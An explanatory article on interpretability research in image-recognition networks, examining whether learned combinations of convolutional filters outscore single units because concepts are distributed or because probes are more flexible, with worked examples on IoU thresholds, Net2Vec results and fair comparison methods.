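# Do filter combinations outscore single units because concepts are distributed, or because the probe is more flexible?

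## What single-unit and combination scores measure

Image-recognition networks turn a photograph into a label through a series of numerical steps. To learn what the intermediate numbers represent, researchers can take a concept such as "dog" and measure how well part of the network detects it. That part can be a single unit or a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. The combination usually scores higher, but there is more than one possible cause. The network may spread "dog" over many units, or the combination may score higher simply because it has hundreds of adjustable weights and a single unit has none.

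### Units, activation maps and labelled concepts

Most of the networks in question are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches the weights. The resulting grid of values is the filter's activation map. Each filter counts as one unit (in networks without filters, a unit is a single neuron). The first layer takes pixels as input and each later layer takes the previous layer's maps, so a value deep in the network can depend on a large region of the image. AlexNet, an early deep network for images, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer. The later VGG-16 has 512, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions.

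Scoring a unit on "dog" requires images in which the dogs are marked. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset for this purpose, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which later studies still use. It merges five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For most concepts, Broden has masks that mark which pixels show the concept, but textures and scenes have only a label for the whole image. A pixel can belong to several concepts. For example, a black pixel that one of the source collections labels "left front cat leg" counts as cat, leg and black.

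The number of images per label varies widely. Colours average 59,250 images each, objects 491 and scenes 38, and a label needs only ten to stay in the dataset. Having few images hurts a learned combination more than a single unit, because the combination has to set hundreds of weights from them.

### Scoring one unit

The procedure of Bau and colleagues treats each unit as a ready-made detector for each concept in turn:

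1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map. The network needs no further training.
2. Pool the unit's values over all images and positions, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smoothly between grid points. Mark every pixel above the threshold.
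4. Count the pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. This is intersection over union, or IoU. Both counts run over the whole set of images before the division, hence "set IoU".
5. Repeat for every pairing of unit and concept, and keep the best match.

The count excludes images with no labels from the concept's category, because a missing mask in those images may only mean that nobody drew one.

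The last step can start from the unit or from the concept. Bau and colleagues start from each unit, find the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A comparison with combinations has to start from the concept and find the unit that fits it best, as Fong and Vedaldi (2018) do in *Net2Vec*. They pick the best unit on training images, then compute the single-unit score on separate validation images. The separation is necessary because the best of 256 units owes part of its lead to luck on the images used to pick it.

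IoU penalizes both labels that are too narrow and labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary unit that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit's IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.33 for "cat" and 0.5 for "animal". They also run two sanity checks on 18 measures, making a concept's labels too sparse or too generous and seeing whether the score drops. IoU is one of the five that passed.

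IoU scores look low to anyone used to classification accuracy because outlining an object is much harder than detecting it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports IoUs above 25% for its best bus and airplane units, and those count as very good. A unit with a much lower IoU can still detect an object fairly well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to airplanes in a VGG-16 network trained to name scenes, although "airplane" was never among the training labels. The unit's IoU was only 9.0%, under a slightly looser threshold of the top 1%, but a simple cutoff on its peak value separated airplane photographs from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A gap in IoU therefore can't be compared directly with a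 gap in accuracy.

### Scoring a combination

A probe is a small model that someone trains on the activations of a finished network to predict a concept. The network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers: they take a reading at some layer and leave the layer as it was. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

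score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the layer's n units, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until high scores go with images, or pixels, that show the concept. To decide whether an image contains a dog, each a can be the average of one activation map. To outline the dog, the probe computes the sum afresh at every position. Its result on held-out images is the combination score, and the combination score minus the single-unit score is the score gap.

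A single unit is a linear combination in which every other unit has zero weight, as Fong and Vedaldi point out for their segmentation probe. At each pixel, the probe adds up the weights of all units above their thresholds, maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, and marks the pixel if that value exceeds 0.5. If one unit has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the value is 0.73 where that unit is above its threshold and exactly 0.5 everywhere else, so the probe marks the same pixels as the unit would alone.

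The set of possible combinations includes every single unit in the layer, plus infinitely many other detectors. The best combination therefore scores at least as well as the best unit on the training data. This holds for any network, even one with random weights, so a positive gap on training data does not by itself show that concepts are distributed.

The guarantee does not hold on held-out data. Weights that fit the training images too closely can fail on new ones, and training may also stop short of the best weights or optimise a quantity that only roughly follows IoU. Fong and Vedaldi found concepts for which the learned weights scored lower than the best single filter, mostly concepts with few training images or very small objects. A positive gap on held-out images is therefore a real finding about the probe and the activations together. It is harder to draw conclusions about the network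 from the gap, because at least four quite different situations produce it.

### Four readings of a score gap

*Joint coding.* Suppose one unit fires on dogs and sheep, another fires on dogs and cars, and dogs, sheep and cars each cover 100 pixels. Either unit alone marks 200 pixels, of which 100 are dog, for an IoU of 0.5. A probe with a weight of 1 on each unit and a cut at 1.5 marks only the pixels where both fire, which are exactly the dog pixels, for an IoU of 1. Neither unit is enough to pick out dogs, but a later layer of the network can recover "dog" by the same sum. This is distributed encoding, which authors usually have in mind when they report a gap between combination and single-unit scores. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), a paper on tracing visual concepts through a network, starts from this view and describes concepts as "inherently represented across multiple neurons and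 layers".

The usual argument for joint coding, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) puts it, is that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so concepts end up sharing neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recalls a famous example from neuroscience, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell that turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. But having more concepts than neurons does not show that any particular concept is spread across several neurons. AlexNet's 256 units are too few for each of 1,197 concepts to have its own, but one of them could still be a good dog unit while rarer concepts share other units.

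Networks clearly combine units in some cases. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. These units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. However, this network had been trained to output the label "ski resort", so its last layers had to combine some units to produce it. A scene network isn't trained to output "dog", so it need not combine units for that concept.

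If a combination outscores single units because several units encode the concept jointly, a few particular units should account for most of the gap. Adding a missing one to the probe should raise the score sharply, and removing it should lower the score. Changing the activations along the probe's direction should also change the network's outputs about dogs.

A combination can outscore a single unit even when every unit carries the whole concept. Suppose four units each read 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on one unit gives the right answer 84% of the time. Averaging n units divides the noise by the square root of n, so averaging all four halves it, and the same threshold is right 98% of the time. The 14-point gap comes from averaging out noise across redundant copies, not from the concept being divided among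 the units.

Trained vision networks do contain copies. The 2020 study found more than one unit for concepts such as "airplane" and "head". In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of the last hidden layer, switched off the rest and measured the error without retraining. Beyond a critical subset size, the excess error shrank as one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, as the error of an average of independent measurements does. But each copy in their experiments was a group of about 50 to 200 neurons, depending on the task, and copies appeared only in wide networks trained with regularisation to zero training error. This is good evidence that a layer can be redundant, but weaker evidence that any given concept has several units that are each sufficient on their own.

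If units are redundant, several should have nearly the same single-unit score, so removing the best one should lower the top score only slightly. The combination score should rise smoothly as units are added, with diminishing returns, and the choice among redundant units should make little difference.

*Assembly by the probe.* A network that sorts photographs of rooms might have a unit for stripes, which helps with wallpaper, and one for thin vertical legs, which helps with tables, but its task doesn't require it to detect zebras. A probe trained on zebra labels will put weight on both units, and the combination may detect zebras rather well. The probe, rather than the network, then contains the zebra detector. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of language, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask the general question: does the representation encode the structure, or "has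 the probe just learned the task?"

Networks contain plenty of information from which a probe could build such detectors, even before training. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network, and the error at recognising handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% within its random layers. Trained networks also retain information they don't need for their task. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) reports that networks classifying shifted digits still encode the size of the shift, which doesn't help identify the digit. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the same for linguistic properties that the main task did not need. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that because the network and the probe are trained separately, a good probe score doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe found.

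In its crude form, assembly predicts that the probe will also do well on arbitrary labels or on an untrained network, where there is no concept to find. The zebra probe would do poorly in both cases, because it relies on stripes and legs, which the network learned and which arbitrary labels do not line up with. The evidence of assembly is that altering the activations along the probe's direction has no effect on the network's output beyond the separate effects of stripes and legs.

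A probe can outscore a single unit by using context. Sheep often stand on grass, so a probe that detects wool and gives some weight to grass will find more sheep in ordinary photographs than a wool unit can. Accuracy alone may not reveal that the probe uses grass. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) demonstrates this for language-model probes, and the same argument applies here. If each image scores 1 for containing a sheep, plus 0.5 for containing grass, every sheep image scores at least 1 and every other image at most 0.5. The score therefore ranks sheep images above all others, just as a score that ignored grass would.

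In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can detect an object from context alone, using Broden images and ResNet50, a widely used vision network. For each of 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe, collected images without the object that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to pick out those images. Although none of the images it learned from showed the object, the second probe detected it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for chance. When they replaced the backgrounds of test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Some of that fall may have occurred because pasted images look unnatural. But probes trained on pixel masks fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% on the same images, which suggests that the change of context was the main cause, although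 these probes also started with lower accuracy. The study did not score single units, which can also respond to context, as when a "sheep" unit responds to grass, so it leaves open how much of the typical gap between single units and combinations is due to context.

If combinations outscore single units because they use context, such as the grass around a sheep, the gap should shrink or reverse for sheep on a beach, and units that respond to the surroundings should have heavy weights. The gap should also be larger for image labels than for pixel masks, where marking the grass as sheep lowers IoU.

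All four explanations can apply to one concept at once. A ten-point gap may come partly from redundant copies, partly from context such as grass, and partly from features the network itself combines. The explanations also make overlapping predictions. Limiting the number of units helps distinguish joint coding from redundancy, random labels and untrained networks detect crude cases of the probe assembling a concept, and new backgrounds reveal reliance on context. But a "dog" concept that the network codes jointly and a "zebra" concept that the probe assembled can give similar results on all these tests, because in both cases a few meaningful units combine into a good detector. Only an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output can separate them.

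## The experiment in which combinations beat single filters

The comparison between single units and learned combinations took its present form in *Net2Vec*. Fong and Vedaldi tested both on the same concepts, layer by layer, and found that combinations usually scored higher. They took part of their method from a 2014 experiment on only 20 object classes.

### Counting units for 20 classes

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for "grandmother cells" in a vision network. The term comes from a conjecture in neuroscience that some brain cells respond only to one very specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. In a network, such a cell would be a unit that fires strongly on every image of one class and on nothing else. They tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type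 network on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They recorded the highest value in each unit's activation map for each boxed object, then measured how well those values separated one class, such as cats, from the other 19. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that came close to being a grandmother cell.

They then counted how many units each class needs. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table gives the counts for some classes.

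| Class | Units needed for 50% of the full score | Units needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of units needed is 10 for half of the full score and 40 for 90% of it. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the layer has a few grandmother-like units but that most of its code is distributed.

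The counts are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. For dogs, two units are enough to get halfway, and reaching 90% takes about 28 more. Those 28 might each supply a missing piece of "dog", or they might be weaker copies that help by averaging out noise. The count would be the same in either case. The researchers also found that the 50 top-ranked units for one class had little overlap with the 50 for another, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code. But the low overlap fits redundancy at least as well, since a class with its own group of near-copies would also share few units with other classes.

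### Two tasks on the Broden concepts

Fong and Vedaldi extended the comparison from 20 classes to nearly all of Broden. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight of the 1,197 concepts had no validation images. They used the other 1,189 for a classification task, in which the probe has to decide whether an image contains the concept. They also used the 682 concepts with pixel masks for a segmentation task, in which the probe has to outline the concept.

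The segmentation probe computes, at each position,

mask value = σ(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here tₖ is 1 where unit k's activation exceeds its top-0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere. The mask value is above the 0.5 cutoff exactly when the weighted sum is above zero.

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps after each batch of 64 images. They made 30 passes through the training images with a learning rate of 0.0001. Most concepts fill only a small part of a photograph, so a probe that marked nothing would be right about most pixels. Fong and Vedaldi therefore gave more weight to errors on the concept's pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the average image, each of its pixels counts 0.95 in the loss and every other pixel counts 0.05.

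This formula has no constant term, which limits what the probe can do. In the earlier example of joint coding, one unit fired on dogs and sheep, another fired on dogs and cars, and a probe found the dogs by marking only the pixels where both fired. The segmentation probe in *Net2Vec* can't do that with those two units. To leave out the sheep, it needs a weight of zero or less on the first unit, and to leave out the cars, it needs the same on the second. The weighted sum then can't rise above zero on the dogs either. The probe can merge the masks of several units with positive weights and remove parts of them with negative weights, so it could isolate the dogs only with more units, such as one that fires on sheep alone.

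Fong and Vedaldi also trained and scored the segmentation probe only on images that contain the concept. If a unit fires on every furry animal, firing on cats lowers its IoU for "dog" only when a cat and a dog appear in the same photograph. Its IoU is therefore higher than it would be if the same masks were also scored on images without dogs.

The classification probe does have a constant, and it uses the activations themselves instead of thresholded ones:

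probability = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ + b),

where mₖ is the average of unit k's activation map. During training, Fong and Vedaldi drew images with and without the concept equally often. They measured accuracy on a balanced validation set, so guessing gives 50%. The learning rate started at 0.1, a thousand times the rate for segmentation, and dropped to 0.01 halfway through.

In segmentation, the single unit is the one with the highest training IoU. For classification, Fong and Vedaldi followed Agrawal and colleagues: they took the unit with the largest weight in the full probe, by absolute value, and learned a new weight and constant for it alone. That unit may not be the best in the layer, so the combination's advantage can look larger than it is. All scores in both tasks come from validation images.

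### How often combinations win, and by how much

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. For each layer, Fong and Vedaldi report the share of concepts on which the combination scored at least as high as the single unit.

| Layer | Units | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 192 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 384 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 256 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
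| conv5 | 256 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, report that combinations beat single units by up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. On a balanced test, a gain of 0.5 means the single unit did no better than guessing and the combination was almost always right. Even for colours, which one might expect a single unit to capture, combinations scored up to four times as high.

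In segmentation, a combination can outscore the best single unit by detecting the concept in images that the unit misses. The best unit often scores zero on an image because no position in its map exceeds the threshold. The best conv5 unit for trains also responds strongly to other things, and 26 other photographs activate it more than any photograph of a train does. Set IoU pools the pixels of all images, so it doesn't show how many images a unit misses completely.

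The segmentation results by layer are hard to reconcile with the idea that a gap between combinations and single units shows how the network encodes a concept. Combinations win most often in conv1, where they do at least as well as the single unit for 91.6% of concepts, against 75.7% in conv5, where units for whole objects are more common. Conv1 units cover only small patches of the image and detect little more than edges and colours. One was the layer's best detector for aquariums, swimming pools and pool tables, with IoUs of 0.25, 0.21 and 0.08, presumably because all three tend to be blue or green. AlexNet is unlikely to have encoded "aquarium" at that depth, in one unit or in many, so combining edges and colours evidently helps a probe whether or not the network has encoded the concept.

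Fong and Vedaldi ran the same comparison on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another image classifier, each trained on ImageNet and on a collection of scenes called Places365. They also tested five more AlexNets that were self-supervised, meaning they had learned without human labels, from tasks such as tracking objects through video or predicting the sound that goes with a scene. Combinations scored 2 to 4 times as high as single units in the networks trained with labels, and 5 to 6 times as high in the self-supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks encode the Broden concepts in a more distributed way.

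That is possible, but a ratio also depends on how low the single-unit score is. An increase from 0.04 to 0.20 is fivefold, while one from 0.12 to 0.28 is just over twofold, although both add 0.16. A network trained without the label "dog" may simply have worse dog units. Because the probe is trained with that label, it would then have to build more of the detector itself, which would also produce a high ratio.

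The networks also differ in how finely their maps divide the image, which affects IoU whatever the units represent. GoogLeNet scored below VGG-16 when Fong and Vedaldi used a late layer with a 7-by-7 grid, but above it when they used an earlier layer with the same 14-by-14 grid as VGG-16.

### How many units a combination needs

To see how many units the combinations need, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the conv5 units by weight and retrained the probe on only the top-ranked ones, as Agrawal and colleagues had done. In segmentation, the average score peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, most categories stopped improving at about 50 units, while scenes came close to their best score with about 15.

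An object thus seems to need 16 units in one task and about 50 in the other, although both use the same layer of the same network. The number therefore depends not only on how the network encodes the object, but also on what the probe has to do, whether it receives thresholded or averaged activations, and how well its training works.

The scores for materials and parts peaked and then fell as more units were added. A probe with all 256 units could match an eight-unit probe by giving the other 248 zero weight, so the fall must come from overfitting or incomplete training. Fong and Vedaldi mention unstable learning as a cause. For these concepts, the dense probe understates how well a combination can score, and a score gap computed from it is too small.

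The averages also hide large differences between concepts. In the supplement, segmentation of airplanes and sofas improves as the number of units grows. Scores for birds and cows peak at a small number of units and then fall slightly, while scores for TV monitors fall a lot. Bottles and chairs score low throughout and do best with a single unit. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to overfitting and to the fact that Broden's pictures of bottles and chairs come from more than one source collection.

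### Where the combination loses

For about a tenth of concepts in classification, and up to a quarter in segmentation, the single unit scores higher than the combination. A shortage of training examples is a simpler explanation for these failures than the concepts having units of their own. Of the 133 conv5 failures in classification that Fong and Vedaldi examined, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images, and all but one involved concepts with fewer than 100.

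Lack of data also explains some of the segmentation failures, since the concept often had only 10 to 100 training images. Others involve objects that fill less than 1% of the image on average. A conv5 map has 169 positions (13 by 13), so such an object covers fewer than two of them. Fong and Vedaldi found training unstable for objects this small, especially in late layers. This instability probably explains part of the decline from 91.6% in conv1 to 75.7% in conv5, because the grid becomes coarser with depth.

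A probe can score lower with more units. The classification probes scored lower on AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow conv5 and have 4,096 units each, than on conv5 itself. The supplement suggests that weights for so many units are harder to learn, but these layers also differ from conv5 in having no activation maps to average over.

### What the learned weights look like

If a combination were built from units that had little to do with the concept, a unit's own score would be a poor predictor of its weight. For each segmentation concept, Fong and Vedaldi correlated the units' IoUs with their learned weights, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for 47% of concepts in conv1, 69% in conv2, 81% in conv3, 79% in conv4 and 82% in conv5. They take this as a link between the single-filter and combination views, because units that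 detect a concept well by themselves also tend to contribute more to the combination.

A statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 256 units, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for p < 0.01 but explains less than 3% of the variation in the weights. With conv1's 64 units, the correlation has to reach about 0.32, so part of the rise from 47% to about 80% comes from later layers having more units. Any sensible training procedure would also favour units whose masks overlap the concept, even in an untrained network. The result makes it unlikely that combinations generally rely on irrelevant units, but it does not show whether the network itself combines the relevant ones.

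Individual units fit more than one explanation too. The supplement lists 13 conv5 units with an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts each. Three of them detect dogs:

| Unit | Dog | Cat | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 0.19 | 0.17 | not listed |
| 130 | 0.15 | 0.26 | not listed |
| 176 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Three units have similar scores for "dog", as redundant units would. But all three also respond to cats, as one would expect if the network identified dogs by combining units that it shares among animals. The segmentation scores can't show which explanation is right, because the "dog" probe only has to distinguish dogs from whatever else is in photographs of dogs, which rarely includes cats.

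Classification does require the probe to reject images without the concept, but the probe can use the surroundings to do so. Fong and Vedaldi treated each concept's weights as a vector and found its nearest neighbours, the concepts with the most similar vectors. In segmentation, the nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat" and "horse". In classification, they are "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same pictures as dogs, and the nearest neighbours of "bedroom" are "headboard" and "bed". The classification vectors also group sheep, cows and horses apart from cats and dogs, and group birds with airplanes. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these groupings to context, such as outdoors, indoors and sky.

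In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) put objects on new backgrounds and tested *Net2Vec*-style segmentation probes on more than 50 concepts in seven networks. The probes had often learned something about the background as well as the object, and some did worse on road scenes.

### From a higher score to "multiple filters are required"

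Fong and Vedaldi conclude that "in most cases, multiple filters are required to code for a concept". Later work, such as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), repeats this as an established result. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) extends the comparison to newer networks, testing a single unit, a combination of 16 units and a combination of all units on six convolutional and transformer models. In its example outlines from EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, the full combination did best and the single unit worst. But the single unit's mask included every position with a positive activation, and a stricter cutoff might have improved its result.

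The *Net2Vec* gains appear on validation images, so they are not just the advantage that any combination has on its training images. For most concepts, the activations of several units together contain information that the chosen unit lacks, at least in a form the probe can use.

"Required" is a stronger claim because it concerns how the network codes the concept. *Net2Vec* includes no control task, so it doesn't measure how much a probe of this size could learn by itself. It also tests only trained networks, with no baseline that has random weights or rotated units.

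Schwalbe and colleagues explain why a good probe score needs such a comparison. Suppose a network passed its input on unchanged. The image would still contain everything needed to find the dog, since people can find it there, and a powerful enough probe could find it too. The score alone would then suggest that the network had learned to represent dogs. Like Fong and Vedaldi, they address this by allowing only linear probes. This reduces what the probe can build by itself, but a linear probe can still combine stripes and legs into a zebra detector, as in the imaginary example.

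## Putting the two scores on equal terms

A score gap should reflect only the difference between using one unit and using many. In published comparisons, the two sides often differ in other ways too, which can create a gap or hide one.

| Mismatch | Side it favours | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The single unit has a fixed threshold | Combination | Tune the threshold for each concept on training images |
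| The unit with the largest weight in the dense probe stands in for the best unit | Combination | Search all units |
| Researchers pick the unit by IoU but train the combination on a per-pixel loss | Single unit | Set the combination's cutoff by IoU too |
| Only the combination can use negative weights and a constant | Combination | Fit a weight and a constant for the single unit |
| The score leaves out images without the concept | Either | Train and score both sides with such images included |
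| Researchers pick the unit on the same images they score it on | Single unit | Pick on training images, score on held-out ones |

### The threshold

*Network Dissection* and *Net2Vec* both mark only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. This caps the unit's IoU, however well it detects the concept. Suppose a unit marks a fraction t of all positions in the dataset, and the concept covers a larger fraction p. The overlap can't exceed t, because the unit marks no more than that. The union can't be smaller than p, because it includes the whole concept. Therefore

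IoU ≤ t / p.

With t = 0.005 and p = 0.02, the ceiling is 0.25. A unit could respond more strongly to every position of the concept than to any other position in the dataset and still score only 0.25, because the threshold excludes three quarters of the concept.

Eight units with the same threshold can together mark up to 4% of positions, twice the concept's coverage. Suppose four of them are perfect detectors in this sense, but each responds most strongly to a different quarter of the concept. Each unit alone has an IoU of 0.25, while a probe with positive weights merges their masks and reaches 1. Any one of the four would also have reached 1 with a threshold at the top 2%, so the gap of 0.75 comes entirely from the threshold.

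The ceiling matters most for colours. Each Broden pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of positions and a single unit can score only about 0.055 on it. (The figure is approximate because enlarging a coarse activation map slightly changes the marked area.) Covering 9% of positions takes at least 19 units, even if their masks never overlap. Coverage alone could explain much of the large improvement Fong and Vedaldi found for colours, and why colours needed as many as 128 units.

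Most objects are too rare for this ceiling to matter. The average Broden object appears in 491 of more than 60,000 images. Even if it filled half of each, it would cover only 0.4% of all positions, less than the 0.5% a unit marks. Rare concepts have a different ceiling, p / t, because the unit has to mark more than the concept covers. An object that fills a tenth of each of its 491 images covers about 0.08% of positions, which gives a ceiling of 0.16 if false alarms count on every image. *Net2Vec* counts only images that contain the concept, so this second ceiling doesn't apply. The fixed threshold can still lower a unit's score, because a unit marks nothing in a photograph of a dog if its response to the dog is too weak to reach its own top 0.5%.

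Because of these ceilings, an IoU of 0.30 can mean either a poor unit or an unsuitable threshold. With the threshold at 0.5%, even a perfect unit would score only 0.30 on a concept that covers 1.7% of positions, or on one that covers 0.15%. This bears on a common complaint about *Network Dissection*, which *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes, that even the best example units reach an IoU of only 0.30 and that the 0.04 needed to count as a detector is low and unexplained. Comparing counts of detectors is no safer, because in their supplement Fong and Vedaldi require an IoU of 0.20 from a combination but only 0.04 from a single unit, which favours the single units.

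Zhou and colleagues had good reason to use a tight threshold, since they wanted to name each unit. They tried thresholds from the top 0.25% to the top 4%, and the looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. For example, a unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both matched "brown" best. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same pattern for 100 randomly chosen units, with more colour labels at looser thresholds and more object labels at tighter ones. It argues that mask size can't fully explain this, and that a neuron responds to different concepts at different activation levels. If so, a unit has no single correct threshold, and its score on a concept is fair only at the threshold that suits that concept.

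There is a precedent for tuning it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied networks that generate images, and set a separate threshold for every pairing of unit and concept. They chose the threshold that maximised

mutual information of the two masks / joint entropy of the two masks

on a separate validation set. This ratio is 0 when neither mask carries any information about the other, and 1 when each fully determines the other. With these thresholds, one unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34.

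When the comparison uses IoU, maximising IoU directly is simpler. One can threshold each unit at, say, the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of its values, and keep the unit and threshold that together give the highest IoU on the training images.

### Searching for the best unit

For classification, *Net2Vec* refits the unit with the largest weight, positive or negative, in the dense probe. The refit takes care of the threshold, but a large weight doesn't make a unit the best detector, for three reasons:

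- Redundant units share their weight. If two identical dog units have a weight of 1 each, a less accurate unit with a weight of 1.5 comes out on top.
- Weights depend on the scale of the activations. A unit whose values are a tenth as large needs ten times the weight for the same effect.
- A unit can have a large weight because it corrects others. If several units respond to all furry animals, a cat unit with a large negative weight helps the probe find dogs, but it makes a poor dog detector by itself.

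Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation fixes the scale but leaves the other two problems.

The supplement gives some idea of how much this matters. Fong and Vedaldi tried both ways of choosing a unit for segmentation, and the unit with the largest weight differed from the unit with the best IoU in only a few cases. The two may differ more often in classification, because the activations there keep their different scales. For six of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, the chosen conv1 unit did worse than guessing, with accuracies from 44% for trains to 49% for cats and chairs. Testing all 64 conv1 units would show whether any of them can detect a train.

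Such a search takes little compute. For conv5 and all 1,189 concepts, it requires about 304,000 fits, but each has only one weight and one constant.

### IoU against a per-pixel loss

In segmentation, *Net2Vec* picks the single unit by IoU, which is also the final score, but trains the combination on a per-pixel loss. A lower loss doesn't always mean a higher IoU.

Suppose a concept covers 5 of every 100 pixels. One mask marks 3 of the 5 and nothing else, for an IoU of 3/5 = 0.6. Another marks all 5, plus 10 of the remaining 95, for an IoU of 5/15 = 0.33. The *Net2Vec* loss gives each concept pixel a weight of 0.95 and every other pixel 0.05. The first mask gets 3 concept pixels and 95 others right, for a weighted total of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 95 = 7.6. The second gets 5 and 85 right, for a weighted total of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 85 = 9.0. Training therefore pushes towards the second mask, although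 its IoU is much lower. This mismatch favours the single unit, so the *Net2Vec* segmentation gaps could be too small.

It helps to tune the combination's cutoff after training, by trying several and keeping the one with the highest IoU on the training images. The combination should get this tuning anyway if the single unit's threshold is tuned. Another option is to train with a loss that follows IoU more closely, such as Dice loss, which is based on twice the overlap of the two masks divided by the sum of their areas.

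Training can also fail. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* reuses the *Net2Vec* loss and notes that this loss, unlike standard cross-entropy, isn't convex, so training can get stuck far from the best weights. The paper fits a separate set of weights to each image and counts how often the result has an IoU of zero. In one layer of DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, this happened for 96.6% of images when all weights started at 1, and for 1.2% when they started at 0. A low combination score may therefore reflect the starting weights rather than the layer, so it is worth repeating the training from several starting points before accepting the score.

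### Sign, offset and scale

A dense probe can learn from a unit that goes quiet. If a unit fires on everything except sky, a negative weight turns it into evidence of sky. *Network Dissection* looks only at a unit's highest values and would give the same unit an IoU near zero for "sky". The difference favours the combination, and it disappears if the single unit gets a weight w and a constant b of its own. The unit then marks a position with activation a wherever

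wa + b > 0.

If w is positive, this means a > −b/w, and if w is negative, it means a < −b/w, so the mask covers the unit's low values instead. Fitting a weight and a constant to a single unit therefore amounts to choosing a threshold and a direction. Doubling both w and b doesn't change the mask, so their scale affects how fast training proceeds but not the score.

Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation probe has no constant term. When they retrain it on one unit, every positive weight therefore gives the same mask, and every negative weight gives an empty one. They mention the learned weight as one reason why the score can differ from that of the best filter, but it has very little effect without a constant. The lack of a constant also restricts the combination, so both the single-unit and combination probes should have one.

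### Images without the concept

Zhou and colleagues count false alarms on images without the concept, whereas *Net2Vec* leaves those images out of its segmentation scores. Leaving them out hides the false alarms that single units and filter combinations produce on them, which favours whichever produces more.

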